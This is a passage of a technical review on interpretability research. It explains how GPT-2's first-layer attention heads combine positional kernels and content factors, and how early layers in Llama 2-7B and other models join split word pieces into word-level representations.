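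The position–position term rises and falls in waves along the text, with high values near the current position. By itself, it would also favour some distant stretches of text, but the linear term counteracts this. Suppose the wave is equally high at the current position and 250 tokens back, and the linear term is 30 lower at the distant position. Softmax then gives the distant position $e^{-30/8}$, or about 2%, of the current position's weight. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied softmax, the waves almost disappeared and the weight concentrated on nearby tokens.

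Some models are designed to penalize distance. The ALiBi scheme, for example, subtracts an amount proportional to the distance between two tokens from their attention score. GPT-2 has no such rule, but training produced a similar penalty in its position vectors and query biases.

This prediction uses position alone, so it should fail for any head that depends strongly on which tokens are present. Kamoda and colleagues compared it with the average attention from position 500 in OpenWebText. The prediction matched head 7 well but not head 1, which attended mostly to the current token. Head 1's token–token term is highest when the two tokens are the same, as they always are when a token attends to itself.

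### A positional kernel and a content factor

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, rewrites these scores as a product. If we fix the current token and its position, the six terms fall into two groups. Three depend on where the earlier token is (position–position, token–position and position alone), and three depend on which token it is (token–token, position–token and token alone). We can call the two sums $P_j$ and $E_j$. Softmax exponentiates the scores, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the attention paid to position $j$ is

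$$\alpha_j = \frac{k_j\,c_j}{\sum_l k_l\,c_l}, \qquad k_j = \frac{e^{P_j/8}}{\sum_l e^{P_l/8}}, \qquad c_j = e^{E_j/8}$$

Here $k_j$ is the positional kernel, the share of attention the head would give to position $j$ if all the tokens were identical. The content factor $c_j$ raises or lowers that share according to the token at $j$.

For example, suppose a head at "iens" can attend to "iens" itself, "_sap" and the token before "_sap". If the kernel gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the content factors are 1, 4 and 1, the products are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum, 1.9, gives attention of about 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11. The kernel alone would have given the most attention to "iens", but the content match more than doubles the share of "_sap". A content factor of 4 corresponds to a score advantage of about 11, since $8 \ln 4 \approx 11.1$.

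The formula would be exact if LayerNorm didn't mix token and position through $\sigma_j$, which depends on both. Gibson replaces the true key with an approximation:

$$k(x_j) \approx \sqrt{d}\left(\frac{(e_j + p_n)W_K}{|e_j + p_n|} + \frac{(p_j - p_n)W_K}{\sqrt{|p_j|^2 + C^2}}\right)$$

In this formula, $n$ is the current position, $d$ is 768 and $C$ is a typical length for a token embedding. He assumes that the vectors have mean zero and absorbs the biases into other weights. The first fraction is computed as if the earlier token were at the current position, so it depends only on the token. The second corrects for the token's real position, using the same length $C$ for every token.

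The denominator in the second fraction works because token embeddings and position vectors are almost perpendicular in GPT-2 (cosine similarities are below 0.15), so the squared length of their sum is close to the sum of their squared lengths. The typical length is only a rough substitute for the true length, which varies between tokens by about 20% either way at a fixed position. But the approximation is exact at the current position, where the second fraction is zero, and it stays accurate at nearby positions, where most heads place most of their attention.

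Gibson tested the approximation on 100 random texts from OpenWebText. He measured the error as the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate attention weights). The error was typically about 0.05, which means about 5% of a head's attention ended up at the wrong positions. The plotted results cover six heads with broad attention (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10), so they don't show whether the approximation works equally well for heads that concentrate on one or two tokens, where a small error in one score could matter more.

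### Three kinds of kernel

Gibson found three types of positional kernel among the twelve heads of layer 0. Local kernels concentrate on the positions just before the current one, slowly decaying kernels spread over many more, and uniform kernels give roughly equal weight to all the preceding text. The kernels tend to keep their shape as the current position moves, as a constant penalty per step would produce. They also change little with the current token, as we would expect if the token–position term is small, so we can describe a head's reach without specifying which token it is attending from.

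A large enough content factor can override the kernel's effect on where a head attends. In the token pairs that Kamoda and colleagues sampled, the token–token term ranged from −35 to 31 in head 7 and from −47 to 127 in head 1. Dividing these values by 8 and exponentiating gives content factors, the largest of which is about 3,800 times the smallest in head 7 and nearly 3 billion times the smallest in head 1. Head 1's position–position term varies by only about 40 over most of the text, which corresponds to a factor of about 150, so position in this head mainly affects how attention is shared among copies of the same token.

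When the kernel decays slowly and the content factors are moderate, the head averages over so many tokens that no single one matters much. Gibson uses this stability to approximate six such heads together as a summary of the surrounding text.

### Three ways of sorting the heads

Researchers have sorted the twelve heads by where each one attends, which pairs of tokens its weights match, and what it writes into the residual stream.

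The LessWrong post on contextual heads groups them by where they attend, as the table below shows. Its word-joining heads are those that attend mainly to the last few tokens. The groups depend on both the kernel and the content factor. For example, heads 1 and 5 are grouped together because of the tokens they match, although they differ in how far back they attend.

For each possible current token, Kamoda and colleagues used only the token–token term to score all 50,257 vocabulary entries as candidates for the earlier token. They then checked whether high scores went to the entries that most often come immediately before the current token in OpenWebText. They measured this with the AUROC averaged over all current tokens, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

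In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small. For each layer, they concatenated the outputs of the twelve heads, before the output matrix mixes them, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting vector. Each feature in the learned dictionary therefore has a separate segment for each head. To estimate how much of a feature comes from a given head, they divided the length of that head's segment by the summed lengths of all twelve. They then read through the ten features with the largest share for each head and described what those features had in common. In layer 0, they singled out three heads.

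| Head | Group by attention pattern | Bigram AUROC | Leading output features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Word-joining | 0.88 | – |
| 11 | Uncertain | 0.81 | – |
| 6 | Contextual | 0.79 | – |
| 0 | Contextual | 0.73 | – |
| 4 | Word-joining | 0.69 | – |
| 3 | Word-joining | 0.63 | – |
| 10 | Contextual | 0.62 | – |
| 2 | Contextual | 0.55 | – |
| 8 | Contextual | 0.44 | – |
| 1 | Duplicate-matching | 0.40 | Variants of "of" (top six) |
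| 9 | Contextual | 0.40 | Long-range context, such as headlines and lists |
| 5 | Duplicate-matching | 0.29 | Duplicate tokens (nine of ten) |

All three methods give consistent results for head 5, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, has output features that mostly mark duplicates, and has the lowest AUROC for ranking common predecessors. The low AUROC is expected because words rarely follow themselves, so a head that scores identical tokens highest should rank common predecessors poorly. Head 9's role is also fairly clear from its broad attention, features that track context over long distances, and weights that show no preference for likely predecessors. Head 7 is the best candidate for joining words because it has a local kernel and the highest AUROC.

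Head 7's matches go well beyond split words. For "chloride" its highest-scoring entry is "aluminum", with "copper" third, and for "Einstein" it is "Albert". Kamoda and colleagues note that most whole-word tokens don't need joining, so a mechanism that only joined split words would have to switch off for them. They haven't found anything in the weights that would switch it off. Head 7 may instead carry forward any closely associated neighbour, with the MLP then responding to particular combinations.

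### Why the rankings disagree about heads 3, 6 and 11

Head 3 belongs to the word-joining group but ranks sixth by AUROC, below two contextual heads and one with no known role, probably mainly because the AUROC leaves out position. To join "_sap" and "iens", a head must attend to a token that is both related and close. Head 3 attends mainly to the last five tokens, whatever they are, so it can pick up "_sap" without a strong match between the two tokens. Head 6 has a better token match but spreads its attention over about 50 tokens.

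Two heads with identical token preferences, and therefore identical AUROCs, could differ greatly in how useful they are for joining words if their kernels differ. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a local kernel gives the previous token 0.4 and a broad kernel gives it 0.03. In both heads, the previous token has a content factor of 10 and all the others have 1. The local head gives the previous token $4/(4 + 0.6)$, or 87% of its attention, while the broad head gives it $0.3/(0.3 + 0.97)$, or 24%. The broad head would need a content factor of about 216 to reach 87%.

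The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. A head would get the same value whether its likely predecessors scored one point above everything else or fifty, but the attention weights after softmax would be very different. Token frequency might also account for some of the AUROC, including head 7's. Common tokens such as "the" come before many words, so a head whose token–token term simply favoured common tokens could score well without distinguishing particular pairs. The token-alone term could then cancel that preference, and in head 7 it does tend to favour rare tokens.

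These weaknesses make it hard to say anything definite about head 11. Its AUROC of 0.81 suggests that it matches likely predecessors, but its overall attention pattern didn't reveal a clear role. It may be a word-joining head that the pattern-based sorting missed, or its preference for likely predecessors may be too weak, or too widely spread across positions, to direct much attention to the previous token. A direct test would compare how much attention each head pays to the previous token when the previous and current tokens form a single word and when they don't.

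The rankings conflict less than they seem to, because the AUROC measures token preference, while the groups describe the attention that results from token and position together. The attention pattern is the better guide to which heads could join words, because the MLP receives only what the heads actually read.

### What the heads write

Attention weights don't show what a head copies, but the sparse autoencoders help show this. Kissane and colleagues found several kinds of features in layer 0's attention output. Some mark a single token, such as "of". Others mark pairs, such as "S" and whatever follows it. Others respond to small topics, including cars, Apple technology and solar power. These kinds correspond roughly to the context-free, local and wide-context parts of the output, so all three parts seem to be present before the first MLP runs. The study doesn't measure how much of the output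 each kind accounts for.

Layer 0 was also the easiest layer to describe in this way. On average, three features were active at a time, compared with 8 to 21 in the other layers. The team could interpret 97% of a random sample of 30 features. Replacing the attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction kept 99% of the performance that the model would have lost from zeroing the output, compared with 76% to 90% in the other layers. This simplicity fits the cleanup account better than the structured one, because a layer that mostly enriches tokens should need few features at a time.

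But the reconstruction did noticeably worse on sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the bag, where the model has to detect that "John" occurs twice. Swapping in the reconstructed layer 0 output reduced the model's preference for "Mary". The autoencoder had therefore lost something that matters for repeated names but makes little difference to average performance on ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues don't know what it was. A reconstruction can therefore score well on average and still miss something important in the output.

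Head 1 shows why we need to look at outputs as well as attention. Its attention pattern puts it among the duplicate-matching heads, but its six leading features all concern "of". These descriptions are compatible because a head that attends only to copies of one token averages nearly identical value vectors, and the average is about the same for one copy as for five. Apart from differences in position, the current token then determines the head's output. Much of what head 1 writes may therefore not depend on context, and any signal that the token has occurred before would have to come from the position vectors of the copies.

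Kissane and colleagues also estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs. They based this on each head's ten leading features, which were all closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. In another eight heads, all but one or two of the features were related. The estimate covers the whole model, so we can't infer from it how many of layer 0's twelve heads are polysemantic.

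How many jobs a head has also depends on how broadly one defines a job. The team labelled head 10 of layer 5 polysemantic because its features tracked unrelated topics, but said it could reasonably count as a general context head. The same problem would arise with the contextual heads in layer 0. A head that averages the last 50 tokens will respond to cars in one text and solar power in another, and someone could describe this as one job or many.

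The method probably also misses some of the contextual heads' work, because it selects the features that depend most on a single head and tends to pass over those that several heads write together. Six heads with similar kernels could produce many such features, which may be why only head 9 stands out as tracking context.

### Rotary encoding and missing biases

Neither decomposition applies directly to most recent models. In a rotary model, no position vector enters the residual stream, so every term that contains $p_i$ or $p_j$ disappears. If the model also has no query bias and its normalisation step adds no learned shift, as in Llama 3, the token-alone term disappears too. Only a single token–token term remains, and its value depends on the distance between the two tokens.

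Rotary encoding rotates the entries of each query and key in pairs. If $q_m$ and $k_m$ are the two-number vectors for pair $m$, the score in layer 0 is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m |q_m|\,|k_m| \cos\big(\varphi_m + (i-j)\,\theta_m\big)$$

The angle $\varphi_m$ depends on the current and earlier tokens, and $\theta_m$ is the fixed rotation per position. In GPT-2, token and position contribute separate terms to the score, so softmax turns them into separate factors. Here they share a cosine and in general can't be separated this way.

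The fastest pair turns by one radian per position. If the score depended on that pair alone, and two earlier tokens had $\varphi$ values of 0 and $\pi$, the first token would score higher at distances of 0 and 1, but the second would score higher at distances of 2, 3 and 4. The head would have no consistent preference between them. Gibson raises a similar possibility, that a head matches duplicates at even positions and does something else at odd ones. After a preliminary look at Pythia, he couldn't rule out something like this.

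Other features of rotary models make the problem less severe. The slower pairs rotate very little over 50 tokens, so a head that relies on them can compare tokens almost regardless of distance. Pythia rotates only a quarter of the entries in each query and key, and the rest contribute a term that depends on the two tokens but not on the distance between them. In layer 0, normalisation depends only on the token, so each score is an exact function of the current token, the earlier token and their distance. Researchers could therefore compute these scores from the weights without an approximation like Gibson's, though they would need a separate curve over distance for each pair of tokens.

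ALiBi and the scheme in Google's T5 models are much easier to analyze. Both add a number to each attention score. That number depends only on the distance between the two tokens, so the softmax of these numbers is the positional kernel.

The GPT-2 head groups may not have close counterparts in newer models. Busigin and Pinter found no sign that Llama 2-7B's layer 0 carries information from a word's earlier piece to its last one, so that layer may have nothing like head 7. Kissane and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2B and a small two-layer model, but at layers 6 and 1 respectively, not layer 0. Better tools, such as HeadVis, could make it easier to survey the first layers of other models. HeadVis, described in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, plots a model's heads by layer and by measures such as how strongly they copy repeated sequences, so researchers can pick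 out unusual heads to study.

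## How early layers join word pieces into words

The weights of GPT-2's layer 0 show that some of its heads could carry information from "_sap" to "iens", but not whether the model ends up with a vector for "sapiens". Researchers can find that out only by running models on split words and changing their internal computations. These experiments show that models build word-level vectors, and that most of this detokenization happens after layer 0.

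### From "Libertarian" to an inner vocabulary

Kamoda and colleagues trace the term to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons in early layers that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". Such neurons show that an early layer can recognise the combination, but not how it does so or whether later layers use the result.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied how Pythia models recognise two-word phrases. They chose 21 phrases whose words mean something different together, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and searched for neurons that fire on the phrase but not when either word is paired with a different one. They found many, but on a larger body of text these neurons also fired on a wide range of unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responded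 to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

Several neurons together can identify the phrase "social security", although no single neuron can. For illustration, suppose three neurons each contribute 1 for "social security" and no other phrase activates more than one of them. The total is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose summed activity separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other token combinations they observed. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a layer recognise far more phrases than it has neurons. It works well for two-token phrases because only one can end at any position. Gurnee and colleagues left layer 0 out of this analysis because Pythia's first MLP receives information only about the current token.

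Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found different evidence of joining in Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. They trained linear probes to identify the current token, or one of its neighbours, from the vector at each layer. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. It fell in the same way at the last piece of a split word, but not at other tokens. The model may be replacing information about the pieces with a representation of the whole name or word. "Erasure" may be too strong a word, though, because the information could survive in a form that linear probes miss.

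Feucht and colleagues turned the drop between layers 1 and 9 into a score and used it to list the sequences that each model seems to treat as units. In 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered for Llama 2-7B were split words or names, but they recovered fewer than 2% of the split words in the text. For Llama 3-8B, whose vocabulary is four times larger, the share was only 5%. That model's list also included longer expressions such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding".

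Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the vector at the last piece represents the whole word. They split words that Llama 2-7B normally reads as one token (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts") and compared the vector at the last piece with every embedding in the vocabulary. At around layer 15, the closest embedding belonged to the original word in more than 80% of cases.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues copied the vector from the last piece into a prompt for repeating a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word 64% of the time. For about 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

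These studies place the finished word somewhere in the early to middle layers. Busigin and Pinter ran more controlled experiments to find which components join the pieces.

### Measuring whether the pieces became a word

Busigin and Pinter use words that exist as single tokens, because these allow a direct comparison. Llama 2-7B can read "poor" as one token or as the pieces "po" and "or", written here as "po|or". If the model joins the pieces successfully, the vector at "or" should end up close to the vector for the single token. They call this closeness canonicity:

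$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{\text{split}}_{30},\; h^{\text{whole}}_{30}\right)$$

Here $h^{\text{split}}_{30}$ is the residual stream at the last piece after layer 30, the second-to-last layer, and $h^{\text{whole}}_{30}$ is the residual stream at the single token after the same layer. They use layer 30 because the last layer changes the stream to predict the next token.

How a word is split into tokens can greatly change what a model predicts next. Llama 2-7B predicts nearly the same next tokens after "ad|vanced" as after the intact word, but after "advance|d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the final "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

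These differences in behaviour correlate with canonicity. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

### Separating attention from the MLP

Attention and the MLP both contribute to the vector at a word's last piece, so Busigin and Pinter built pairs of two-piece words that share one piece. In each pair, the model reconstructs one word well and the other badly.

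In 6,409 pairs, both words end in the same piece. For example, "po|or" has a canonicity of 0.91 and "err|or" has 0.48. The embedding at "or" is the same in both, so any difference at that position must have come through attention from "po" or "err".

In another 6,254 pairs, both words start with the same piece, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Attention at the last piece reads from the same "fo" in both words, so differences between them should come mainly from how the model processes "lder" and "od".

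For each pair, they patched one component's output at the last piece from the successful word into the run on the failed word (from "po|or" into "err|or", for example). They then measured how close the result came to the successful word's single-token vector, and report the effect as a share of the gap:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

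Each $c$ is a similarity to the successful word's single-token vector. In one set of runs, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.69, which closed 53% of the gap to the 0.91 scored by the successful words themselves.

In pairs with the same last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, the largest effect of any single component. In pairs with the same first piece, copying the same output closed only 1%. This is expected because the attention outputs in the two runs were already nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Copying the output of the layer 1 MLP in these pairs closed 53% of the gap.

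Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention in layer 1 first brings information about the first piece to the last piece, and the MLP then combines it with the last piece's own vector. The evidence for the attention stage is strong. Before any copying, the model's top next token matched its prediction for the intact successful word in 3.5% of cases. Copying a single vector from the intact word raised this to 27.6%, while copying from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

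The evidence that the MLP combines the two pieces is weaker. In "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the MLP's output could differ because "lder" and "od" are different tokens, with no contribution from "fo". In pairs with the same last piece, the MLP's output can differ only if it responds to what attention brought. Copying MLP outputs in these pairs had an effect, but it peaked at 28%, in layer 2. A more direct test would copy the MLP's output from "ho|lder" into "fo|od". If the MLP joins the pieces, the result should move towards "holder" and not "folder".

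### A weak signal from three heads

Llama 2-7B has 32 attention heads in each layer, but only a few carry most of the signal. Copying the output of head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects, so the heads seem to work together. Nearly all of this effect came from the value vectors at the first piece. Copying the queries, the keys or the attention pattern made almost no difference, since the heads attend to the preceding piece in both runs.

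The outputs of these heads point only slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Busigin and Pinter describe the signal as a small nudge that depends on the first piece. The strength of this nudge partly predicts whether the pieces are joined successfully, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

Early attention also moves information between ordinary words, so a further experiment tested whether the effect was specific to split words. It used 1,000 two-word sequences in pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", and copied the layer 1 attention output at "cat" from one run into the other. These sequences have no single-token version, so for both kinds of input the experiment measured similarity to the source run's vector at layer 30. The copy closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8% for split words.

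This comparison leaves out phrases such as "social security", which fall between split words and ordinary word pairs. "Social" changes the meaning of "security", whereas "cat" means much the same after "the" as after "a". If copying layer 1 attention also closed about half of the gap for these phrases, the mechanism would be joining meaningful units in general, but if it closed only about 6%, the mechanism would be specific to split words.

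### What layer 0 contributes in Llama 2-7B

The model begins joining word pieces in layer 1, its second layer. Layer 0's attention plays no visible part in this, but its MLP matters. When Busigin and Pinter set the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece to zero, average canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Zeroing the layer 0 MLP's output there caused a comparable drop, while zeroing any single MLP after layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93.

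The simplest explanation is that layer 1 joins the pieces badly without the extended embedding as input. We could test this by replacing the first MLP's output at the last piece with its average for that token across many texts. If canonicity stayed near 0.95, the first MLP's role in joining would not depend on context.

### Does the model look words up or compose them?

Researchers often describe an MLP as a key-value memory. On this view, each neuron's input weights are a key that the neuron compares with the incoming vector, and its output weights are the value it adds when the two match. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that words are stored this way. Attention would first gather a word's pieces at the position of the last piece, and an MLP would then match the combination to a key and retrieve a stored vector for the word.

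To test this, they split words with common suffixes, such as "eat|ing", and searched for MLP outputs at the last piece that resembled the embedding of the whole word. They found such outputs in about 5% of layers, or one or two of the 32. When they removed these outputs, the share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random changed little.

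This result partly follows from the method, because removing the vectors that most resemble a word makes the total resemble it less. A test of the model's behaviour is more convincing. Kaplan and colleagues split country names into two pieces and asked the model for each country's capital. It answered correctly 88% of the time with all its MLP outputs in place, 74% with random ones removed, and 41% with those resembling the country's name removed.

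Busigin and Pinter argue that early layers join word pieces through a continuous transformation rather than discrete retrieval. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at 1 and then declined, with no threshold or sudden step.

The scaling test can't distinguish strict retrieval from a continuous transformation, because scaling the MLP's output changes the residual stream in proportion however the MLP produced that output. Even if the MLP found "poor" in a strict table and added the stored vector, half the output would add half the vector, and similarity to "poor" would still rise smoothly. A better test would gradually strengthen the attention signal that enters the MLP. Under strict retrieval, the MLP's output should jump once the signal is strong enough for a match, while under a continuous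 transformation it should change gradually.

The two groups' views are also closer than the contrast suggests. Kaplan and colleagues call the model's inner lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors to form a word and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found would fit this middle position, since each responds to particular combinations of tokens but only their sum identifies a phrase.

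### Longer words

Words with more pieces take more layers to join, though not in proportion. Busigin and Pinter measured this by copying the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, between words that differed only in their first piece, such as "part|ic|ipa|tion" and "ant|ic|ipa|tion". For words of two pieces, the copy closed 80% of the gap by layer 2. A third piece added about three layers, but each further piece added less than one, and words of six pieces reached 80% by layer 6.

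The distance between the differing piece and the end of the word also matters. Three-piece words that differed only in the middle reached 80% at layer 3, compared with layer 5 for those that differed at the start.

The middle pieces seem to pick up information about the first piece and pass it on. To test this, Busigin and Pinter took words that the model joined successfully and replaced the vectors at the middle pieces with those from the partner word that it failed to join. Both words had the same tokens at these positions, so the vectors could differ only in what they had gathered from the first piece. Canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% in words of three pieces and 21% in words of five.

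Each middle piece had its effect over two or three layers, and this range shifted about one layer deeper with each position in the word. Replacing all the middle pieces of a five-piece word at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the separate replacements added together. The middle pieces can therefore partly substitute for one another in relaying information.

In a relay, the vector at an intermediate piece such as "ic" carries information about "part" that another position uses one or two layers later, so the relay is hard to describe as tidying up a single token.

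### Why GPT-2 takes longer than Llama

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiments on twelve models and found both stages in all of them, but the depth varied a great deal between models. The table shows how much of the gap they closed by copying the residual stream at the last piece after layer 1, and the first layer at which such a copy closed at least 80%.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers | Gap closed after layer 1 | 80% closed: two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
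|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 82.8% | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
| Pythia-410M | Rotary | 24 | 74.0% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 62.2% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-1B | Rotary | 16 | 59.9% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 51.9% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 25.8% | 7 | 10 | 11 |
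| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 15.7% | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 4.0% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 2.3% | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Position encoding is the only design feature examined that separates models that join word pieces in fewer layers from those that need more. Joining reportedly takes 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding and 5 to 10 in models with learned position vectors. Size, depth, tokenizer and training data don't divide the models in the same way. For instance, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but GPT-J finishes joining two-piece words by layer 1 and GPT-Neo by layer 5.

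Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head in a model with rotary position embeddings can attend directly to the preceding token because its attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. A model with learned positions would first have to compute from two absolute positions that the tokens are adjacent. They haven't tested this explanation, and it doesn't fit well with GPT-2 small, which uses learned positions but has some heads in layer 0 that attend mainly to the last few tokens.

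A smaller difference is that all three Pythia models need one more layer than Llama 2-7B for two-piece words, possibly because of how their blocks are laid out. Pythia's blocks run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the layer 1 MLP can't use the output of layer 1 attention. The earliest MLP that can is in layer 2.

The GPT-2 rows show why weights alone are not enough evidence. GPT-2 small's layer 0 has heads whose weights match word pieces, but in two larger GPT-2 models almost none of the gap closes by the end of layer 1. Some information about the first piece may already have arrived by then. These models keep drawing information from the first piece until layers 5 to 8, so later attention could override the copied vector with information from the failed word. The results still show that the first two layers don't deliver enough information to determine the word.

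### Predicting failures from an early layer

If the early layers do most of the joining, their vectors should already reveal whether it worked. Busigin and Pinter tested this by ranking split words by canonicity and keeping the top and bottom fifths. They then calculated the direction from the average vector of the failures to the average vector of the successes:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

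Projecting a new word's vector onto $\hat{d}$ gives a score. After layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, this score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. These figures are somewhat inflated because leaving out the middle 60% of words makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

At layer 2, a direction fitted to isolated words also worked for different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91, so the vector at the last piece still depends mostly on the word itself. The same direction became much less accurate in later layers, as context from the rest of the sentence accumulated.

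### How far the results extend

Canonicity requires a single-token version for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could study only English words that the tokenizer would normally leave whole. Their experiments don't cover words that the tokenizer always splits, like "sapiens", for which joining matters most in practice. Such words may also be easier for the model, because "_sap" followed by "iens" appears in its training data, while "poor" rarely if ever appears as "po|or". Kaplan and colleagues report a 64% success rate, which shows that models often form usable vectors for such words, but not that the same heads and MLPs build them.

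Canonicity also compares a split word's vector with the model's own single-token vector. A split word could lead to sensible behaviour through a quite different vector and still score as a partial failure. The same problem affects any method that searches for the original embedding in later layers.

### Is joining words cleanup or computation?

Joining looks like cleanup, and canonicity measures this almost directly by testing whether a split word ends up where the intact word would have. Kaplan and colleagues found further evidence when they tried to enlarge Llama 2-7B's vocabulary. They extracted the joined vectors of split words, converted them into new vocabulary entries with linear maps, and adjusted these in a short training run that left the model's own weights unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly with the new entries, compared with 52.2% before.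 Later layers can therefore use a joined word much as they use an ordinary embedding.

The same experiment shows that joining word pieces takes more than averaging their embeddings. When Kaplan and colleagues used that average as the new entry for each word, accuracy dropped to 47.3%. A good vector for the word contains information that the average lacks. To produce it, the model has to find the earlier pieces, move information between positions and combine it in a way that depends on the particular pieces.

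Layer 1 of Llama 2-7B joins word pieces into words, so its output depends on an earlier token, and later predictions depend on that output. This rules out the narrow cleanup account of the layer. Joined words fit both the broad cleanup account and the structured one, so deciding between those two requires results that a better tokenizer couldn't have supplied.

Names and phrases come closer to being such evidence, because no practical vocabulary could hold every phrase that has its own meaning. Probes by Feucht and colleagues suggest that early layers handle names in much the same way as words split into pieces.

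### Unusual tokenizations

Models can handle much worse cuts than "po|or". *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on text split into tokens at random points or into single characters. Across 20 benchmarks, models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters.

Models' answers are robust in this way only after instruction training. Zheng and colleagues found that models without this training also capture the meaning of such text, but they continue it as if it contained spelling mistakes, and their output gradually turns into nonsense. A model's answers are therefore a poor guide to how well its early layers have joined the pieces.

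In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models text split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the model's vectors with the vocabulary's embeddings and counted how many of the text's usual tokens were among the five closest matches at any position. On an easy science test, the highest share of these tokens found in any layer was 96.8% for Gemma-2-9B, 69.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and 53.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

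Models with higher recovery don't always perform better. Qwen had the lowest recovery but lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy on that test when given single characters, while Llama lost 35.8 points. Qwen may represent the words in a form that this method can't detect. Yang and colleagues report a stronger link between early recovery and robustness among models of the same family.

In one experiment, they also blocked attention between characters of the same original token in the early layers, and both recovery and accuracy dropped substantially. This fits the account of Llama 2-7B in which early attention has to bring the pieces together before the model can form a word.

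In another experiment, they removed the direction of each recovered word from the vectors at its characters, from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Accuracy fell most when the removal started early. This is partly expected, because an earlier start means removing the direction in more layers. The results for Llama-3.2-3B are more informative. Only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in its early layers, but removing them greatly reduced accuracy. Far more were recoverable in later layers, where removal made little difference. The model seems to use the words soon after it forms them.

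These findings come from English, and models do worse in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested models across 27 languages and six tasks. Splitting text at random boundaries lowered average performance by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Splitting it into single characters lowered performance by 41%, 16% and 21%, respectively. Languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces were more sensitive to these changes.

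Further training on varied tokenizations reduced the problem, and training on English alone also helped with other languages. This suggests that part of the ability to join word pieces is general, because English training should do little for other languages if joining relied only on a stored list of words. However, Ghosh and Jyothi measured only the models' answers, not their internal vectors.

### Misspellings

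A misspelled word is harder to recover than a correctly spelled word split into pieces, because the misspelling changes the sequence of letters. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted, inserted or swapped characters in single-token words, the vector at the last piece matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layer, half the rate for words they had only split.

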